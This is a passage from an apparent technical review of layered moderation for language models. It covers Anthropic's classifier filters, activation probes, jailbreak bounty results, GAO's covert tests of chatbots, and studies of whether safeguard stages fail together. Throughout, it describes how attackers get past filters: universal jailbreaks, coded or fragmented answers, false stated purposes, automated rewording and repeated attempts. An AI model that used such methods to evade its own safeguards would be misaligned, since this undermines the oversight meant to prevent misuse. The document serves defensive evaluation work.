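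Current detectors do far better on the adversarial recordings in ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that a commercial detector caught at least 99.9% of fakes from 15 of the contest's 16 attack types, including both kinds of adversarial filter. The detector's main weaknesses were an ordinary speech synthesiser and audio compressed twice. The paper also cites a public leaderboard on which four other commercial detectors have equal error rates from 0.38% to 0.79% on the same contest data. In 2024, one company's contest entry had an error rate of 5.5%.

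Systems that use one model both to verify the speaker and to detect fakes have had more trouble. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a model whose scores for some fakes overlapped with those for genuine customers or casual impostors. Six of the contest's seven adversarial attack types were among those it confused most. The model's size or training data may explain this result as much as its combined design does.

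The strong commercial results show that detectors can learn to catch known alterations. But the contest's recordings are years old, and none of these 2026 results comes from an attacker who optimised recordings against a current spoof detector and a current verifier together.

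## Moderation before, inside and after a language model

The checks in a voice login all examine the same recording, whereas chatbot moderation examines the user's prompt, the model's internal activations and the answer at separate stages. An attacker writes only the prompt, but its wording can affect the later stages too, because the activations and the answer depend on it.

### One request through four stages

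A user who asks a chatbot how to purify a certain chemical may be revising for an exam or trying to make a weapon. A service can block the request with an input filter, the model's own refusal, a probe or an output filter.

The input filter is usually a guard model, which checks the prompt before the language model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trained one. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts and answers on both kinds of subject. The researchers translated and reworded this material, and disguised some of it in the style of known attacks, so that the filter would learn to recognise a subject in many forms.

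Input filters have a lot to process. In a sample of Claude's traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the average answer was about 600. If the service waits for the filter's decision before answering, the user waits longer for the first word.

The second obstacle is the model's own refusal. Developers train models on examples of harmful requests, including attacks that worked on earlier versions, until the models refuse them. Refusal adds almost no delay, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. But in Anthropic's early experiments, this training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. The training also causes false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of the 1,000 chemistry queries that Sharma and colleagues collected from real users.

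A probe works while the model is processing text. In its simplest form, it calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations and converts the result into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit w and b to examples of harmful and harmless text and leave the language model unchanged. The added computation is negligible.

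Probes can judge the prompt or the answer as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to judge the answer, using scores averaged over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word would be less likely to stop a harmless reply. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones, and training on long prompts directly cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Conversations with several turns also remained difficult, as did jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

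Sharma and colleagues' output filter estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer while the model is still generating it. To make estimating after every token easier, they used a type of classifier that had been less accurate in their tests.

This kind of filter can act too late, after the user has seen the start of the answer. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 1.17% produced harmful information before the output filter stopped them. The filter can also stop a harmless answer because of one high score, and a longer answer gives it more chances to do so.

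Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of the input and output filters together, looking for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false alarms within fixed limits. On one collection of multi-turn conversations, for example, the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

### How the prompt links the stages

Let x be the prompt and M(x) the model's answer. An attack on a pipeline with all four stages succeeds only if:

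- the input filter accepts x;
- the model answers instead of refusing, and the probe accepts the activations;
- the output filter accepts M(x);
- M(x) is still useful to the attacker.

A voice attacker can edit a recording directly, but here the attacker can change M(x) only through the model, which may misunderstand the prompt or answer it differently next time. Even with this indirect control, the two filters' misses are not necessarily independent, because a prompt can also influence the form of the answer, and an answer may look harmless to a filter that hasn't seen the prompt.

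Cunningham and colleagues report attacks of this kind on Anthropic's two-filter system, and others that kept the input filter from recognising the request. A prompt that does both gets past the whole pipeline, even though each filter may have classified its own text reasonably. The harmful meaning is clear only from the prompt and answer together, which Anthropic's later classifiers examine as a pair.

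Sharma and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and trained the input filter to block prompts that try to make the answer unintelligible to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt, whatever the subject. The input filter is therefore more likely to block a prompt that helps the answer past the output filter. This deliberately creates the kind of conflict between stages that makes an attacker's search harder. The filter may also wrongly block prompts from users with an innocent interest in codes and ciphers.

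The attacker faces another conflict, because disguising a request tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker may be able to find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

Poor answers may also be easier to catch. Sharma and colleagues found that their output filter did better on attacks using unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones. They suggest that the unfamiliar attacks produced stranger answers, which looked more suspicious. Another likely reason is that the prompts were new in form, but the answers often resembled those in the filter's training data.

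### Context that the user supplies

A speaker verifier compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint that the caller can't change. A chatbot's filters usually have no such reference. They judge a request partly by its context, most of which the user writes, including any stated purpose.

It is reasonable to consider context, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same question, and a service that ignored the difference would have to refuse both or answer both. But a false purpose can cause errors at several stages at once. If it makes a request seem legitimate, the input filter, the model and the probe may all be less likely to flag or refuse it. An output filter that checks only the answer doesn't process the claim itself, but the model may fit its answer to the supposed purpose, which could make the answer look legitimate too.

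A believable lie can therefore make several filters fail together, and adding more filters that read the same conversation would give limited protection against it. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) makes the related criticism that the attacker writes the signal on which the safeguard depends.

Developers can reduce this dependence by using information from outside the conversation. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, lists access control as one of five current safeguards, alongside monitoring, filtering of training data, safety training and tests before release. A service that checks people's identities before granting access to a model has evidence about them that they cannot change by rewording a prompt. Such checks are less practical for a chatbot open to everyone.

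### Anthropic's two filters under attack

Anthropic first tested a prototype that put an input filter and an output filter around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both filters were modified copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so all three stages shared a base model. Detectors that share a base model tend to miss the same inputs.

The company invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on nearly all questions in a subject. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported attacks obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine attacks obtained more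 than six answers at that level, but many of these answers scored well because they were long and full of loosely related technical detail.

The apparent universal jailbreak in one report came from a fault in the service, which could still send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged an answer. The user therefore received harmful text even though the filter had caught the attack.

The prototype's main weakness was that it wrongly refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so its resistance to attack is weak evidence of what a usable filter could achieve.

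Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts through systems with different protections. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input filter | 2% |
| Trained refusal and both filters | 0.5% |

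Trained refusal stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input filter then stopped about six in seven of the rest, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of those that remained. Calculating how far the two filters' misses overlap would also require the output filter's miss rate when used alone.

Even with no protection, 84% of the prompts failed. Sharma and colleagues think participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so that the prompts no longer served the attack's purpose.

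Anthropic then built a more practical version using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained it to recognise only chemical weapons, and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with both filters added. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7%. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

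The effect on people with technical questions was much larger than that average. In the collection of 1,000 chemistry queries, the filters blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model had refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level test. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as the underlying models improve.

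The researchers had prepared the 10,000 attacks in advance. Some targeted filtered systems in general, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a particular defence as an attacker can. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate against an open-source pipeline from 0% to 71% by designing the attack for the whole pipeline.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened its own system to the public for a week. According to Anthropic, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the chatbot and spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used an attack that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

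The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to find out by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have updated a working service after the first success. But the design failed again when Cunningham and colleagues later tested a two-filter system of the same type. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the normal detail. Finding one took 27 hours on average, by the participants' own estimates.

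### Why one universal jailbreak matters so much

Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, it works on most questions in the subject, so one in 300,000 conversations is a more serious miss rate than it may sound. Sharma and colleagues' model of the danger illustrates how much this changes the risk.

They imagine a weapons project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Detailed help from a chatbot gives each step a 95% chance of success, and help with half the detail gives it a 50% chance. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker facing the filters gets detailed help with 60% of steps and partial help with the other 40%. The average chance of success per step is then:

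0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the steps are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million. Without the filters, the probability is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and acknowledge that the steps of real projects vary in difficulty and that people can recover from mistakes.

A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption, because it provides detailed help at every step and restores the 7.7% chance. If one attacker in 100 had such a jailbreak, attackers' average chance of success would rise from about 2 to about 770 in a million, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from that one attacker. The average success rate per question would barely change, so an operator who tracked only that rate could overlook the danger.

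### Commercial chatbots at the end of 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used chatbots, in spring 2026 and released the results in November. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out a feasible attack, each in less than 12 hours. Two tests concerned explosives and two the electrical grid. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The chatbots assembled existing information in hours, while GAO would have expected the work to take weeks or months.

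The services' safeguards responded in every test, with measures such as refusing requests, removing information and suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got round them with common techniques. Repeated attempts alone can get an input past a strict pipeline. If the pipeline misses only 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

GAO ran one test on each chatbot, so the results don't provide success rates or a fair ranking. It labelled the services A to D without naming them. The results also don't identify the stage that failed, because a refusal can look the same to a user whether it comes from the model or a filter.

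The choice of subjects may also have mattered. The training material for Anthropic's 2025 chemical weapons filter listed bomb-making and sabotage of infrastructure among the subjects it should let through. By design, such a filter has a miss rate close to 1 on those subjects, so protection depends mostly on the model's own refusal. The filters in use in spring 2026 may have covered more, but a strong result on chemical weapons does not show how well a service protects against other kinds of attack.

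In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he wrote did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Ortutay (2026) covered in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

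A filter that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next even if its miss rate stays the same, because a more capable model can do more harm each time the filter fails. If a successful attack becomes ten times as harmful, the miss rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected harm constant. Anthropic could achieve some of that reduction by making its existing filters stricter, but its 2025 prototype refused 44% of traffic, so stricter filters could turn away many legitimate users.

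## Measuring whether moderation stages fail together

A company can add another filter instead of making its existing ones stricter. The new filter helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss, and according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured this for any pair of safeguards around a language model. In a study from August 2026, revised in November, they attacked seven safeguards separately and together. In October, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared pattern-matching rules with language models on a fixed set of test cases, without an attacker.

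### Seven safeguards and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put their safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran an automated search that reworded the text around each one, trying about 720 versions. The search favoured versions that the safeguard accepted and that came closest to getting an answer. They ran a separate search against each safeguard three times, from different random starting points, making 300 attempts per safeguard. A language model then graded the answers.

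In a second attack, another language model rewrote its prompts based on the target's replies, trying only about 24 versions per request. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Safeguard | How it works | Search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds text that encourages the model to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | Reads activations from an early layer | 75% | 21% |
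| Token-anomaly filter | Looks for unusual tokens in the prompt | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | Looks for passages that are improbable as ordinary text | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters several copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies both the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% |

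Only the guard model, Llama Guard 3, made a large difference to the search. Five of the other six safeguards left the success rate within the margin of error for the undefended model. The likelihood filter blocked none of the search's fluent prompts, but it did block all 100 prompts from an older type of attack that appends improbable text.

The guard model did much worse against the rewriting attack than against the search, even though the rewriting attack had one-thirtieth as many tries. The search surrounded a request with framing sentences that the guard model flagged as an attempted jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attack changed the request itself until it looked harmless. An attacker who used both methods would have succeeded in 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%, compared with 3% for the search alone.

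Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard model still stopped about 81% of the rewriting attack's attempts. However, 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard model contributed little. This comparison probably understates the guard model's effect, because each attack on a safeguard started from prompts already improved during the undefended run. Even so, an operator who had tested the guard model only against the search would have expected it to cut attack success by 96%.

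### Three ways to measure overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one:

- **Request overlap.** The researcher attacks each safeguard separately and checks whether the same requests succeed against both.
- **Prompt overlap.** The researcher gives both safeguards the same prompts and checks whether they miss the same ones.
- **Stack success.** The researcher attacks the assembled pipeline and counts how often the attack works.

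Suppose one safeguard accepts only formal prompts and another accepts only casual ones. Separate attacks might get all 100 requests past each safeguard, so request overlap would be complete. But no prompt that passed one safeguard would pass the other, so prompt overlap would be zero. Stack success could still range from 0%, if no prompt could satisfy both safeguards, to 100%, if an attacker could always find a mixed style that passed both. An attacker targeting one safeguard at a time would have no reason to try that style.

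The exact formula for the joint miss rate applies to prompt overlap, where both stages judge the same input. It is correct for the prompts the researcher has, but an attacker who targets both stages will produce different ones.

### The same attack with no safeguard

Request overlap looked high at first, with phi ranging from 0.488 to 0.646 among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. For the six pairs that did, phi was 0.110 or less, mainly because attacks on the guard model almost never succeeded, which left few successes to correlate.

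To find out how much of this overlap came from the safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared repeated runs of the search against the undefended model. The three pairs of runs had phi values of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, a phi of 0.620 means two runs both succeed on about 67 of 100 requests, compared with 55 if their successes were independent. No safeguard was present, so this correlation came from the requests, the search and the grading.

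No pair of safeguards had a phi more than 0.026 above the control average. The two probes had the highest phi, 0.646, but this was within the range of the three control values. These probes read the same network and were trained on the same examples, so they were the pair most likely to fail together if shared design caused shared failures in this stack. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, with a control average of 0.296 and no pair more than 0.030 above it.

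Much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some requests succeeded against almost every safeguard, and others almost never did. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average phi for the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. With a different statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. The share also depended on the attack and the target. It was 48% for the rewriting attack and 34% when they repeated the search on Llama-2-7B, a model of similar age that refuses much more readily.

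The control helps explain the correlation, but phi is still well above zero, so these results do not show that the safeguards are independent. Two safeguards that each let 74% of attacks succeed, with a phi of 0.585, would both fail on about 66% of requests instead of the 55% expected if they were independent. The extra failures matter equally to the operator whether they come from a shared design flaw or from requests that are easy to get answered.

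The experiment also could not easily have distinguished two safeguards that shared every weakness from two that had only the difficulty of the requests in common. When the researchers repeated the search against the same safeguard, phi averaged between 0.42 and 0.65, depending on the safeguard. Two identical copies of a safeguard, attacked separately, would therefore score about the same as two runs with no safeguard.

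Grading errors add some noise, but less than the search does. The grading model changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded in 4.7% of repeated checks of the same answer, so the researchers had it judge each answer five times and took the majority. Two sets of verdicts on identical answers had a phi coefficient of 0.926. One researcher also graded 618 answers, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the model's verdicts. The researcher found more successful attacks than the model did and disagreed with it on 17 of 80 answers for which all five of its verdicts had agreed. With the human labels substituted, the control average was 0.594, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

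### When two filters agree because neither works

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured prompt overlap by giving every safeguard the same 800 prompts. These were the final prompts from one round of searches, 100 from each of the seven safeguards and 100 from the undefended model.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked no prompts. Both passed everything to the model, so their results always matched each other and those of the undefended model, giving a phi of exactly 1 for each pair. Because neither filter blocked anything, that phi does not by itself show a specific shared blind spot. The token-anomaly filter blocked only seven prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786.

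The researchers set the thresholds of these four weak filters to reject about 1% of ordinary instructions. At that setting, the filters did almost nothing against optimised prompts, so comparing pairs of them couldn't show whether their methods were different enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the undefended model on the same prompts to show whether a filter changes the outcome.

A high block rate can also overstate how much protection a detector adds. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so its results had a phi of 0.965 with those of the undefended model. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its phi with the undefended model was 0.520, so it stopped more attacks that would have worked.

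### Attacking the assembled stack

An operator who has tested each safeguard separately can estimate how often attacks will get past the full stack by counting the requests that got past every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on six full stacks. One stack omitted the guard model, which did nearly all the blocking in the others.

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Estimate from separate attacks | Direct attack |
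|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |

The direct attack succeeded 57.3% of the time against the six-safeguard stack, compared with the 47.3% estimated from separate tests. Attack success against the best single safeguard was 64.7%, so using all six helped, but by less than half as much as estimated. The direct attack also did better than the estimate on all four pairs, and no pair was safer than its better member alone.

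Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, which separate tests cannot reveal, but chance probably explains part of it. The estimate counts a request only if every separate search succeeded on it, and each search sometimes fails by chance. In two runs against the undefended model with the same setup, about 67% of requests succeeded both times, 7 points fewer than in a single run. The gap for the likelihood and token-anomaly filters was also about 7 points, even though those two filters blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact. A direct attack needs only one successful search, so its measured success rate is not lowered in this way.

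In the first version of the study, the error was in the opposite direction. Separate tests predicted 19% success against six safeguards, but the direct search found no prompt that passed all six for any of the 100 requests. The researchers had set the filter thresholds on the same harmless prompts they used for testing. When they set them on other text, attack success against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. The revised study also started its searches against safeguards from the prompts that the undefended run had produced. Either change could have helped the direct attack. Because the direction of the error changed between versions, an operator cannot assume that an estimate from separate tests errs in a known direction.

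On Llama-2, the direct attack again succeeded more often than estimated against the stack without the guard model (6.3% versus 1.3%). It succeeded 5.3% of the time against the refusal prompt alone, so the other five safeguards in that stack gave no measurable benefit. None of the 300 attempts succeeded against all seven safeguards.

Adding safeguards also made the system refuse more harmless prompts. On Vicuna, the full stack refused 83% of them, compared with the 60% predicted from separate tests, and let 2.3% of attacks succeed. The guard model alone refused 26% and let 3.0% of attacks succeed, a difference in attack success too small to distinguish from chance. On another set of 400 harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, the full stack refused 99.5%, compared with a predicted 90%. Even without safeguards, the model refused 16% of that set.

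### Probes and refusals in newer models

Vicuna and Llama-2 are too old to show how closely a probe's misses match a newer model's refusals. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) examined this in 15 open models, most of them newer, including several from the Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. They tested 38 ways of detecting harm from a model's activations. Their prompts included persuasive wording and jailbreak-style disguises, but they did not optimise any against the detectors.

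To compare the detectors fairly, Mishra and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. At that setting, detectors that read the activations just before the model's reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

However, the improvement was greatest for the detectors that followed the model's refusal decision most closely. The researchers identified this dependence by comparing detector scores on prompts that one model refused and another did not. A detector that responds only to the prompt should give similar scores in both models, whereas one that follows the refusal decision should give a higher score in the model that refuses. Some of the extra catches were also less useful than they seemed, because the model had already refused in other words or softened its answer. The researchers missed these cases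 because they counted refusals by searching for standard phrases.

A detector that mostly measures how inclined the model is to refuse can still catch requests that the model nearly refused. But it will probably miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer, where a second stage matters most.

Detectors that read activations at the end of the user's request, before the model begins to form its reply, depended much less on the refusal decision but were also less accurate. In all 15 models, a simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard, a published detector that reads activations at this point. Other probes at the same point did about as well as classifiers that used only a numerical summary of the text. Because the more independent detectors were weaker in these tests, an operator would need to measure how well each detector works together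 with the model's refusals to know which to choose.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang studied stages that check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools. An agent might run a command that deletes files or sends a password to a stranger, so a pipeline can check each command before the computer runs it. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One of the five stages was a set of hand-written rules that matched patterns in the text. The other four were judges, which were general-purpose language models (three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) that gave a verdict on each action.

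Phi is hard to interpret as a practical benefit, so Yang converted each stack's joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For two stages, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. If the stages are independent, their joint miss rate is the square of this mean, so they score 2. Two stages with equal miss rates that miss exactly the same inputs score 1, because the second stage catches nothing the first missed. A score above 2 is possible if the stages tend to miss different inputs.

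The table compares two judges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, with the combination of rules and Claude Opus.

| Pair | Missed by each | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Phi | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 | −0.02 | 2.06 |

The two judges each missed 59 of 560 actions (10.5%), and both missed the same 29 (5.2%). Dividing the natural log of the joint miss rate by that of the geometric mean of the individual rates gives −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32, so adding the second judge gave about a third of the benefit of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 7/560 (1.25%), which gives −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. The rules missed more actions than Haiku did overall, but they caught many more of the actions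 that Opus missed.

The other combinations followed the same pattern. Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 independent layers, and the rules with any one judge to between 1.80 and 2.13. Three Anthropic judges were equivalent to only 1.47. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of test cases. Pairing it with the other judges gave between 1.31 and 1.43, so using judges from different companies added little independence.

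This measure differs from the effective number of judges in Kohli's study of nine models. Kohli used a formula based on the average phi between pairs:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

Here k is the number of judges. The formula counts nine judges as 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. It describes how much information a panel provides when its members vote. Yang's measure instead uses the number of inputs that every member gets wrong, which is what matters in a veto pipeline. In Kohli's data, all nine judges are wrong on 5.1% of items and the geometric mean error rate is 32.4%, so Yang's formula gives 2.6 layers.

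Both formulas can mislead readers who ignore individual miss rates. Yang tested a second set of rules that missed 86% of dangerous actions. If those rules were paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, the pair would score about 1.87 layers even if the rules missed everything the judge missed. The score looks close to independence only because the rules miss so much by themselves. Yang therefore reports each stack's minimum possible score alongside its actual one. For the two pairs in the table, the minimum is between 1.00 and 1.06.

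### Why a better layer may add nothing

A stage's miss rate includes inputs that other stages already catch. Reducing those misses improves the stage's individual score but doesn't reduce the number of adversarial inputs that pass every stage.

Yang's clearest example is a set of 87 dangerous actions, mostly involving cloud services and access permissions. The original rules missed 46 of them and Claude Haiku missed four, but only two got past both. Yang then added a pack of rules written for cloud services.

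| | Original rules | With the cloud rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the rules | 46 | 29 |
| Missed by Haiku | 4 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 2 | 2 |
| Equivalent layers | 2.03 | 1.81 |

The new rules caught 17 more actions, but Haiku and each of the other three judges had already caught all of them. The number of equivalent layers fell even though the stack was as safe as before, because the measure compares the joint miss rate with the individual ones. An operator should therefore not use it alone to decide whether a change has made a stack safer. The number of inputs that every stage misses is a more direct test.

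A stage with a mediocre score can also catch many actions that the other stages miss. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and added either the remaining judge or the original rules. Across the four groups, the remaining judge caught 21 actions that the group had missed, while the rules caught 31, even though the rules on their own missed more actions than three of the four judges.

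These counts depend on whether a referral to a human counts as a catch or a miss. Judges could refer an action instead of allowing or blocking it, and the OpenAI judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The second rule is stricter and applies when nobody is available to review referrals. Under it, the remaining judge adds 22 catches over the four groups and the original rules add 86. Yang found that five of the study's conclusions changed with this choice.

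### What each design can show

Yang's results are good evidence that two language models tend to miss the same dangerous actions when nobody is attacking. All six pairs of judges had significantly correlated misses. The result held when Yang collected the verdicts again with different versions of the Anthropic models. Individual miss rates changed a great deal (one version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 actions and an earlier version missed 21), but the judge pairs still scored well below two layers.

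The evidence that rules and judges are independent is weaker. Yang found no significant correlation between their misses, but one could easily go undetected in a small study. Before collecting the new verdicts, Yang decided to claim independence only if the data could rule out that a miss by the rules doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the judge. None of the four pairs met that standard. The difference between rule–judge pairs and judge pairs was clear only when Yang combined all three collections, because the margins of error overlapped in each one alone.

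All three collections came from the same project as the rules, and people wrote the dangerous actions as test cases. When Yang tried 558 risky commands collected by another team, every stage missed most of them. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rule–judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49 on these commands, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own cases. Judge pairs scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but by a smaller margin. Much of the overlap between rules and judges came from commands that were hard for every stage.

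Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from difficulty. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other stages were used to define a hard case and how referrals were counted. Disguised commands did not seem to cause the overlap, since they got past two judges together less often than ordinary commands did, although there were very few such cases.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's study is more relevant to attackers who adapt to the defence, but most of its safeguards barely worked at the chosen thresholds. It also covers only two small models from 2023 and single-message requests. A current commercial model with stronger classifiers could produce very different rates. The study still shows that the same stack can look strong or weak depending on the attack, so any measurement of overlap should be reported with the attack used.

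Neither study attacked a combination of rules and current language models. An attacker might be able to change the wording that the rules respond to without making the action look more dangerous to a judge. The near-zero correlation in Yang's data would not protect against that.

Overlap is also hardest to measure in the pipelines where the answer matters most. All five of Yang's stages missed the same action only twice in 560 cases, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack let through none of 300 attempts on Llama-2. The true success rate could still be as high as 1% even if those attempts were independent, and they were not, because they were repeated attacks on the same 100 requests. To show that a strong stack's rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need about ten times as many tests and would have to run them again for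 each new kind of attack.

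## Designs that reduce joint failure, and what they cost

If several stages of a pipeline miss the same inputs, the operator can change the data each stage receives, hide the stages' decisions from attackers or retrain the stages together. Most of these changes help less against an adaptive attacker than against ordinary harmful inputs, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Stages that read different evidence

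A single change to a recording can fool two stages that both analyze it. A bank can avoid this by adding a check that doesn't depend on the recording, such as asking the customer to approve the login in an app on their registered phone. Suppose half of an attacker's recordings pass the voice stages, but the attacker controls the customer's phone in only 1% of cases. If these events are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. They may be related, though, because a stolen phone can contain voice messages that the attacker can use to clone the owner's voice. The extra step also delays every customer and shuts out those without a suitable phone.

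Chatbot designers have less outside evidence, but they can use stages that process a conversation differently. In Yang's tests, hand-written rules and language-model judges overlapped less than pairs of judges did. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from pairing a probe with a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either score alone.

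In an example with Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe needs only about 1/20,000 of the computation of a small separate model, but Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same attacks they tested it on, and nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the combination.

Detectors that read different parts of the same network may still fail on the same inputs. Part of the overlap between Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes came from the choice of texts, because the early probe was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless text than at recognising harm.

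### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Stages can also fail together when the evidence they check differs too much from one stage to the next. Attackers got past Anthropic's two separate filters by splitting a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces or by getting the model to answer in coded language.

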